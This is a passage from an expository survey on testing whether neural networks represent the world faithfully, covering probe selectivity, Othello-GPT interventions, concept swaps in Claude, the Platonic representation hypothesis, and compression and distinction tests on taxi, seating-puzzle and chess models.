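Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this problem. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 categories they used for parts of speech, and a word kept its tag wherever it appeared. These tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The table shows their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018.

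| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 internal units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 internal units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech. But the large nonlinear probe learned the random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

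Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The slightly higher accuracy on the first layer may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that random tags do not test the probe alone, because activity that identifies each word makes the tags easier for any probe to learn. It reports a probe with a selectivity of only 19.8, the lowest in its comparison, although a different test had suggested that this probe was the least able to learn a task by itself. Selectivity is therefore more useful for raising doubts about a probe's result than for confirming it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats high selectivity as a sign that the activity encodes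 the property, which is reasonable as long as nobody concludes that the network uses the property.

Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcuts they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning help it recover the answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the position clue but removes any other link between the states and their labels. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes scored higher than these controls by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

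### A network that knew only lists of moves

Controls help establish that information is present, but testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention. The best-known example comes from the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

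Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, with one token for each playable square, and nothing in the input indicated that there was a board or which squares were adjacent. The next move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games does not explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a version trained after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

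The team then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer, a nonlinear probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26.2% at that layer of an untrained network with random weights. If the probe had been computing the board state by itself, it should have done well on both networks. Training had therefore put information about the board into the network's activity.

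To test whether the network used this information, the team altered its activity until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, then let the network finish its calculation. They compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had eight legal moves, they took the network's eight highest-ranked moves. Each illegal move among them counted as two errors because it also displaced a legal one. Against the altered boards, the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors. The intervention reduced this to 0.12, or about one illegal move in every 17 cases.

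The intervention worked even on boards that no legal game could produce, averaging 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network could not have encountered these boards in training, so this is strong evidence that it calculates moves from a representation of the board.

Li and colleagues altered several layers in turn because, when they changed only one, later layers drew on activity from before the change and partly undid it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activity to scratch paper on which several layers write parts of the board while others are already reading it. It also notes that altering just one layer still had some effect.

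### "Mine" and "yours"

A linear probe of Othello-GPT misclassified at least 20% of squares, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was not linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the errors to the probe's labels. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy when trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), but never exceeded 75% with the labels "black" and "white".

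The difference arises because a linear probe cannot compute a disc's color from its ownership and whose turn it is. Suppose ownership is 1 for "mine" and 0 for "yours", and turn is 1 if Black is about to move and 0 if White is. A disc is then black in the cases (1, 1) and (0, 0), and white in the cases (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the probe gives ownership the weight a and turn the weight b, and adds a constant c, its totals for the two black cases add up to a + b + 2c, and so do its totals for the two white cases. The probe therefore cannot give positive totals for both black cases and negative totals for both white ones.

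The network's format suits its task because the rules are the same for both players. It also made intervention simpler, since Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity at each layer. This worked as well as the original method, with 0.10 errors on average.

A failed probe does not show that information is missing, because the network may represent it using different variables from the ones the researcher trained the probe to predict.

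Nanda and colleagues also found a limit to the network's reliance on its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where that representation became correct. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. But intervening on the board representation still changed late-game predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the representation and simpler rules.

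### One board, many small rules

A person would work out an Othello board by applying the same rule for flipping discs after every move. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found that the network works very differently. For example, if a player has placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is wrong if B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct it.

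The network also predicts moves using many separate rules. Individual neurons in three of its layers detect 75.2% of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal almost perfectly, with separate neurons for separate squares. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played so far, which helps because corner and edge squares are rarely legal early on. The report suggests that the network probably has only a large collection of such rules, but it does not rule out a compact algorithm alongside them.

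This may reflect the network's design more than shallow learning. Nanda and colleagues point out that replaying a game move by move would take as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60, but Othello-GPT has only eight. A reader of the 2024 report added that the network cannot use its finished board for one move to calculate the next board, so any workable method has to use partial results.

Othello-GPT represents the current board accurately and uses that representation, but its calculation of the board is not organised like the rules of Othello. It models the board much better than it models how moves change the board. The experiments also do not show which assumptions would guide the network's learning on a new task. Tests of inductive bias address that question.

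Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. All seven represented the board in similar ways, and a method that did not need labelled boards recovered it with up to 99% accuracy. The original result is therefore much less likely to be a peculiarity of one network. These findings do not add evidence that the models use their board representations, and a study of chess found that decoded boards mostly had no causal role.

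### Maps of places and dates

Unlike Othello-GPT, which was built for one game, Llama 2 is a family of general-purpose language models. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) tested whether these models represent where places are. The study ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through the models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. For the largest model, probes accounted for 91% of the variation in location across the world, but only 36% within New York City. They also accounted for 84% of the variation in when historical figures died.

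A probe could produce such a map from a model that represents only which country each place is in. It would learn the average position of each country from the labels and put every French town at the centre of France. The map would look roughly right, but the countries' positions would be stored in the probe and not in the model.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training. They then measured the share of places that the probe put closer to a town's true location than it put the town itself. For the largest model, this share was 7.1% when training included the country and 16.4% when it did not. Guessing would give 50%. The probe put unseen countries in roughly the right direction but not the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has a map of its own, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude.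 They add that the model might produce the same result by representing which larger or smaller regions a place belongs to.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that respond strongly to location or date, which they consider very strong evidence that the model uses this information. These neurons are better evidence than a probe, because nobody trained them on coordinates. But a neuron may respond to location without affecting any answer about geography, and Gurnee and Tegmark say elsewhere that they "barely scratched the surface" of how the model uses its maps. The information is clearly in the model and organised at least roughly like the world, but whether the model uses it remained largely untested.

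Later work suggests that a model's use of a representation can also depend on the prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes interventions on internal activity that encodes the layout of a small artificial world. Language models used this activity more when the prompt included a few worked examples, but even then only partially.

### Changing an unspoken step in Claude's reasoning

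Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied much larger models at Anthropic. Instead of training a probe on labelled facts, they measured how small changes to the activity in one layer affect the words a model goes on to produce. For layer ℓ they calculated

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>]

Here h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the activity in layer ℓ at token t, and h<sub>final,t′</sub> is the activity in the final layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction is the effect of a small change in h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> on h<sub>final,t′</sub>, and E averages this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts. Combining J<sub>ℓ</sub> with the model's final step, which turns activity into token scores, gives a pattern of activity for each token in the vocabulary. The team calls this method the Jacobian lens.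 Unlike a probe, it isn't given answers, so it can't memorise them.

In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team then swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activity unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

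The same representation can also serve several purposes. Swapping the representation of "France" for that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

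Another experiment shows that a model can represent something without using it for the task at hand. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal representations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" during both tasks, although only the first depended on it. This supports Harding's choice to apply her criteria to one task at a time.

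The team also compared the lens with a more conventional method, which represents an unspoken step by averaging the model's activity over many prompts that imply it. The lens captured only about 10–15% of the variation in this average. Swapping the captured part alone changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. That fell to 6% when the team held the captured part fixed. A fidelity score based on all of a model's activity could therefore mostly measure activity that the reasoning being tested hardly uses.

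The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so the failures with numbers may mean that the model calculates with them elsewhere or that it represents them in a form the lens can't detect. An exchange shows how a state affects the model, but not whether what the model has learned is true. If the model had wrongly learned that ants have four legs, replacing "spider" with "ant" would consistently produce the answer 4.

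Anthropic both built the models and ran the experiments. It invited outside experts to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, including the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness had inspired the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the team was still developing its report during their exchanges, partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but it does not replace replication by another group.

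### The same picture from two different networks

Two networks can produce identical outputs but be organised very differently. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues illustrate this with networks that each draw a single picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour. Because the picture covers every possible input, the researchers could compare the networks' behaviour completely. They could also display each neuron's response to every pixel as a picture.

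One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained another to reproduce the same picture in the conventional way, by repeatedly adjusting its weights. The two networks produced matching pictures, but their neurons' responses formed orderly parts of the skull in the bred network and looked disorganised in the trained one.

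Kumar and colleagues call the disorganised kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. They contrast it with a unified factored representation, in which each concept has a single mechanism and separate concepts stay separate. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to produce fractured, entangled representations, even in large models.

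For example, a network can draw a symmetrical face by calculating each pixel's distance from the middle line and using the same rule for both eyes. Another network can use a separate rule for each eye. Changing one weight in the first network may widen both eyes, whereas a similar change in the second widens only one. If that weight also affects the background, the network is entangled as well. The table of distances between the five towns is fractured like the second network, because the third town's position affects four separate entries.

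Kumar and colleagues worry that fractured models will generalise badly where training data are scarce, and be worse at learning and at creating new things. For example, a network that does arithmetic separately for physics and for calculus could learn a better method in one without improving in the other. Their less fractured networks were much better at varying a whole concept when someone changed a single weight.

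The experiment proves that networks with the same output can differ in how well ordered they are inside. It is much weaker evidence about language models. A network that draws one picture is trained on every pixel, so it gains nothing from rules that would also work on new inputs, while a language model must constantly predict text it has not seen. Kumar and colleagues present their paper as a hypothesis and do not claim that conventional training necessarily causes fracture. The evidence from other networks is mixed. Othello-GPT's separate rules for separate squares look fractured, but a single pattern for "France" that affects answers about its capital, language and continent looks unified, at least in the trials where the exchange worked.

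### Do different networks arrive at the same map?

Researchers have also looked for signs of fidelity by comparing networks with one another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable models converge on the same representation of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things. Text and images are like two shadows of one world, so models that learn enough from either should represent that world in the same way.

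Their mathematical argument concerns how often things occur together. Suppose rain appears in 10% of scenes, umbrellas appear in 10%, and both appear in 5%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only 1%, so they occur together five times as often as chance predicts. Under idealised conditions, some learning methods make the similarity between two representations depend on the logarithm of this ratio:

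K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If photographs and captions both recorded every scene completely, a model of either would learn the same K. But real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and photographs do not show what people are thinking.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea with 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. For each pair, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then calculated what share of the two lists matched. If four of the ten matched, that pair scored 0.4. The average score across all pairs was higher for language models that were better at predicting text.

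The comparison of two faulty maps of the five towns used a simple version of this measure, with one neighbour instead of ten. It gave a perfect score to the map that doubled every distance. It would do the same for a map that put the fifth town at 100 km instead of 10, because the fourth town would still be its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the idealised argument implies models should agree on distances, while the neighbour score measures only which items are close to each other.

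Later studies have weakened and revised the claim. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extended the comparison from 1,024 pairs to as many as a million, and the link between a model's language ability and its score became weaker as the collection grew. One likely reason is that a small collection may contain only a few pictures of dogs, so two models can agree by recognising a dog, but in a large one they must agree on which dogs look most alike.

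*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that making networks deeper or wider can raise their similarity scores even if they have nothing more in common. To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled which items were paired and measured how high the scores got by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

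*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes part of this conclusion. It reports that, after a similar correction, models still agree on relations across the whole collection as well as among neighbours, and that this agreement generally grows with model capacity. The agreement weakens as the study requires numerical distances to match more closely. Both studies therefore find that models agree more on how things are related than on how far apart they are.

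Even perfect agreement between models would not establish fidelity, because both could have learned the same errors. Language and vision models learn from overlapping parts of the internet, where people choose what to photograph and what to mention, and often repeat the same mistakes. Shuffling the pairs controls for agreement that comes from the size of the networks, but not for agreement that comes from shared data or shared errors.

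A fairer test would be to train models on sources that overlap as little as possible and compare the models' representations with independent measurements of the world, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with latitude and longitude. Researchers could also put the same false claims into two otherwise separate training sets. If the models then agreed on the false claims as closely as on the true ones, their agreement would reflect what the training sets had in common, whether or not it was true.

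## Can fidelity be tested from a system's outputs?

Looking inside a network requires access to its weights, which many developers keep private, and a probe may find information that the network never uses. Another approach is to check only whether a model's outputs fit the world it is supposed to represent. The simplest check, which Li and colleagues used on Othello-GPT, is to give the model the moves of a game so far and see whether it predicts a legal next move.

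Legal moves are weak evidence that a system tracks the state of a game, because a program with no information about the board can sometimes make them almost every time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs and a program picks columns at random without seeing the board. A column can contain anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of boards with no full column is (1,000/1,001)<sup>7</sup>, or 99.3%. On all of these boards, any move the program makes is legal.

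Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules if it allows exactly the legal moves after every possible history. But a model with a nearly perfect record may have recovered no more of the rules than the random program.

### Same state, same future

Their remedy applies to any world that works as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state for every legal move. If two histories lead to the same state, the same continuations must be legal after both. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, any two different states in the smallest automaton that fits the rules have some continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be long. For one pair of Connect-4 boards, the shortest has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> continuations of 29 moves do not distinguish the boards.

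This gives two tests. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model separates them in the right places. The scores are

recall = |B ∩ D<sub>m</sub>| / |B|

precision = |B<sub>m</sub> ∩ D| / |B<sub>m</sub>|

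D is the set of continuations that are legal after the first history but not after the second. The boundary, B, contains the members of D that become illegal after the second history only at their last move. D<sub>m</sub> and B<sub>m</sub> are the same sets according to the model, and vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. Recall is therefore the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. In the compression test there are no real differences, so precision is 1 if the model makes none and 0 if it makes any.

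In a game with two columns, L and R, that hold two discs each, the histories LR and RL both put one disc in each column, so the legal continuations are L, R, LR and RL. After LL the left column is full, so only R and RR are legal. The boundary between LR and LL is therefore L and RL.

A program with a short memory might rule out a column only if the last two discs went into it. After LR, it allows LL, which would put three discs in the left column. After RL, it rules out LL, because the second L would follow two discs in a row in that column. LR and RL produce the same board, but the program allows different continuations, so it fails the compression test. A next-move test on these histories would not detect the error, since the program correctly allows both L and R after each. In the distinction test, the program correctly allows L after LR and not after LL, but it allows RL after both,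 even though RL after LL would put a third disc in the left column.

| Program | Compression precision, LR and RL | Distinction precision, LR and LL | Distinction recall, LR and LL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 1 | undefined | 0 |
| Short memory | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Follows the rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The random program passes the compression test because it treats all histories alike, so neither test is enough without the other.

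A neural network gives every move some probability, so the tester has to choose a threshold above which a move counts as allowed. Vafa and colleagues set it at 1%. They could not check every continuation, so for each pair of histories in the compression test, they sampled 30 continuations that the model generated after one history and failed the pair if the model ruled out any of them after the other. More samples can only reveal more failures, so the published scores are, if anything, too high.

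### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues turned records of New York taxi rides into lists of directions on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections. Each list begins with the origin and destination intersections, followed by turns such as north or south-west. They trained models from scratch on three kinds of route: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that were shortest after they added imaginary traffic, and 91 million random walks.

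The models did very well by the usual standards. The model trained on shortest routes found a shortest route for 97% of new trips, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current intersection from the model's activity. The models scored much lower on the new measures.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
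| Shortest | 100% | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model had the largest training set, but that probably does not explain its lead. The traffic model was the same size and went through its data five times instead of once, so it processed more tokens, but it still scored badly. Random walks reach each intersection by many more routes, which makes it more useful for a model to learn that those routes all end at the same place.

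The random-walk model's result also shows, as Connect-4 did, that testing only the next step can miss errors. The model's compression precision was 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn after two histories, but 50% when they compared full continuations.

The researchers wrote a program to reconstruct the map implied by a model's routes. It drew real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. Using 6,400 routes from the random-walk model, the program produced a map with streets that ran over other streets and streets labelled north-west that left an intersection facing east. Random errors alone would not explain this, because when the researchers added them to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

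They then tested whether the models could handle detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one and let the model continue from there. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

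A driver with an accurate map can recover from a wrong turn, so the shortest-route model's failure to do so is good evidence that it had no such map. It could give excellent directions only from positions like those in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello models from Li and colleagues' work, and one did well while the other did badly. The model trained on random games had a compression precision of 0.98 and distinction scores of 0.99 and 1.00, and nearly all its games remained legal despite detours. This agrees with the internal evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and only 5% of its games remained legal when there was a 10% chance of a detour.

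### Is the map wrong, or is the driver lost?

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) have since offered another explanation for the random-walk model's failures in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the model's internal activity and concluded that it has a highly faithful map but sometimes loses track of its position on that map.

The researchers found a pattern of activity for each intersection, and for 99.6% of intersections they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. The model also uses these patterns to choose moves. When they replaced the pattern for the taxi's position with a nearby intersection's, the model chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection's pattern. The evidence for streets is good but weaker. After the researchers inserted an intersection's pattern and gave the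 model a legal move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets.

The patterns overlap because the model represents thousands of them in a small part of its activity. Late in a long trip, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can outweigh it. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but illegal at the real one. This situation almost never occurs in the training routes, but it occurs often in Vafa and colleagues' tests.

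Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories from the compression test, of which 94 had failed. In every pair, the model's activity after both histories indicated the correct intersection, so the failures must have arisen later, along the continuations. When they kept the histories the same but moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, so the score must measure more than whether the model recognises two histories as equivalent.

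This is a serious objection to inferring a bad map from bad routes, but it has limits. Continually strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the compression score only from 0.524 to 0.691, so many failures remained. For the model trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections, so the internal evidence and the outputs both point to a poor map.

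An output test measures the accuracy of a system's internal representation together with how well the system uses it. That is enough for deciding whether to trust the system's outputs, but finding out what the model has learned requires internal evidence to tell whether an error comes from an inaccurate representation or from poor use of an accurate one.

The amount of training also matters. Vafa and colleagues had trained the random-walk model for only one pass over its data. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models for six passes over the same data, and standard training then gave a compression score of 0.65. Adding an objective that makes a model predict its own next internal state raised the score to 0.71 and the share of routes that survived frequent detours from 85% to 95%. But an objective that makes a model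 predict several tokens at once also reached 95%, with a compression score of 0.64, and a third objective reached 87% with a score of only 0.32. Compression is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model handles detours, although the two had seemed correlated in the original experiment.

### Seating puzzles and the choice of threshold

Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to general-purpose language models, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating plans that the statements so far leave open. "Ann is in seat 1" and "Ben is in seat 2" leave only one plan. "Ann is in seat 1" and "Cal is in seat 3" leave the same plan, so a model should accept and reject the same further statements after either pair.

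GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. The largest Qwen 1.5 model had the highest compression precision, 0.53, although the paper's text gives the maximum as below 0.40.

The scoring method makes the models look less accurate than their individual answers would. A model failed a state if it gave conflicting verdicts on any of five further statements. Suppose it judged each statement correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent. Its two verdicts on a statement would conflict 18% of the time, and it would pass all five only 0.82<sup>5</sup>, or 37%, of the time. By the same calculation, GPT-4's score of 0.21 is consistent with judging 84% of statements correctly. That is poor for such a simple puzzle, but it could come from occasional reasoning mistakes or from an incoherent picture of the seats.

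The taxi models' results depend on the minimum probability at which a turn counts as allowed. The table gives the random-walk model's scores at four thresholds, based on fewer trials than the main results.

| Minimum probability | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
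| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A strict threshold, such as 1%, can separate two equivalent histories if a turn's probability is 1.1% after one and 0.9% after the other. With a very lenient threshold, the model allows almost every turn and starts to resemble the random Connect-4 program. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold, and it is true that no threshold gives good results on all three scores. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer 1%, and a tester who chose 0.01% would have reported a model fairly close to the true map.

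### Playing chess to force a mistake

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by looking only at the move a model chooses. They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal history. Soundness is weaker than full recovery of the rules, because a sound model may leave out many legal moves. They chose this weaker goal because a model can in theory learn from examples to produce only valid sentences, even though learning a language completely from examples is impossible in general.

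One illegal move is enough to show that a model is unsound, so the test uses opponents that try to provoke one. The opponent plays White and makes only legal moves, and the model answers as Black. The strongest opponent looks one exchange ahead and plays the move after which the model would give the highest probability to any single illegal reply. Other opponents play at random, choose the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability, or try to cause errors in a probe that reads the board.

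Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 small models, using four training objectives on each of six collections of games, three random and three from people or chess engines. None of the models was sound. Those with the larger training sets played legally more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary games, but the strongest opponent forced an error in at least 97% of games against the models trained on ten million random games. With standard training, about half of these errors were false announcements that the game had ended, which also break the rules but are a different failure from moving a piece that isn't there.

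Training on more data made models more robust for every kind of game. The model that seemed most robust was trained with standard next-token prediction on 16 million games that people played on the website Lichess. To check its robustness, Balogh and Jelasity replaced the familiar openings with random legal moves. The table gives the share of games in which the model made an error.

| Opening | Random opponent | Strongest opponent |
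|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 11% | about 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

The rules of chess don't change in strange positions, so a model that had learned them should not do so much worse there. Much of the model's apparent soundness came from staying close to games that people play. The Othello model trained on championship games and the taxi model trained on shortest routes failed in the same way.

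Another training objective teaches a model to give equal probability to all legal moves instead of predicting the move played. Unlike next-token prediction on good games, it separates illegal moves from merely bad ones. Among models trained on ten million random games, it lengthened the average game against the strongest opponent from 52 moves to 81. But many of these models broke down suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in the training data. The cause may be the network design, which has no trained way to mark later positions in a sequence, rather than a poor grasp of chess. However, Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 models with the newer LLaMA design, and these were even less sound and made most of their errors before move 150.

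These experiments can disprove soundness but never prove it. An opponent that fails to force a mistake may not have searched enough, and there are too many legal games to check every one.

### Does the decoded board guide the moves?

Balogh and Jelasity could also read the board from their models' activity, often very accurately, and expected the models to depend on it. Three results suggest that most of the models did not. The opponent designed to confuse the probe did so, but was poor at provoking illegal moves. Training a model to make its board readable hardly improved its soundness, even when the probe became almost perfect. When one such Lichess model made an illegal move against this opponent, the decoded board showed the move to be illegal about 98% of the time.

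They conclude that the decoded boards have no causal role in most of the models. The evidence supports this for the boards they decoded, which came from each network's last layer. They did not overwrite a board in the middle layers to see whether the moves changed, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. If earlier layers had already used the board to choose a move, it could remain readable in the last layer without affecting anything there. The result is therefore a strong reason for caution about probes, but it doesn't settle whether these models use a board somewhere else.

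### Testing the leading models of 2026

No one seems to have published compression or distinction scores for the leading models of 2026. The tests suit small models whose probabilities researchers can read. When a model reasons at length before answering, as GPT-4 did in the seating puzzles, calculating the probability of a long continuation would require averaging over all the ways it might have reasoned.

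Newer benchmarks test knowledge of the state directly. *HalluWorld* (2026) takes positions from chess puzzles, plays 14 random legal moves by default, and asks a language model questions whose answers a program can check. Some questions hide the board, so the model has to keep track of the moves. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) requires the complete position after a list of moves, including moves from random legal games. Random play matters because, as *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out, openings and annotated games are abundant in public text, and a model may remember them. Asking for the whole board removes the weakness of next-move tests, since a random program could not answer correctly. But a model may work out the board only when asked, and choose its moves in some other way.

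The closest test of current systems examines world models that they write as programs. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a working program for all 27 open-ended situations, while three other models did so for 16 or 17. A program that works can still misrepresent the situation. Compared with reference versions, Opus 5's programs had the highest coverage of the five models (0.717) and the lowest precision (0.446), measures similar in role to recall and precision in the taxi experiment. Opus 5 therefore included most of the expected structure but added a great deal more.

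It is hard to say whether the additions are errors. All five models departed from the reference on some games, and the study suggests that this was probably because the situation could reasonably be described in several ways. In the open-ended situations, ten of the eleven Claude programs compared in the study involved chance, but only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's eleven did. Chess has one correct set of rules and Manhattan has one street map, so a tester can mark a deviation as wrong. But for most of what people ask language models about, nobody has a complete list of the states or of what may follow from each.

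## Does accurate prediction show that a system has learned the law behind the data?

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also governs tides and falling objects. Kepler's rules describe the orbits astronomers had recorded, while Newton's law also covers situations nobody had observed.

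The tests in the previous section check whether a trained model is consistent at the task it was trained for. The taxi study team has since developed a test of what a model assumes when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use it to examine whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravitation or only Kepler's laws of planetary motion.

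### Testing what a learner assumes

A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to favour when several fit the data. Someone who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 has a bias towards simple series. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner beats another on average across all possible patterns, so a learner that does well on some patterns must favour them. A model that has learned a law should therefore favour patterns that depend on the state the law describes.

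The inductive bias probe tests this in four steps:

1. The researcher chooses a supposed state, such as the position of the discs on an Othello board.
2. A program gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, so any two lists of moves that lead to the same board share a label.
3. The researcher fine-tunes a copy of the model on 100 labelled examples and records its predictions for other inputs.
4. The researcher repeats this 100 times with new labels and checks which inputs the copies treat alike.

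A board missing from the examples has no correct label, so the test measures consistency rather than accuracy. Despite its name, this probe does not read internal activity, so it makes no difference whether a network stores discs as "black" or as "mine". The two scores are

R-IB = P(m<sub>D</sub>(x) = m<sub>D</sub>(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

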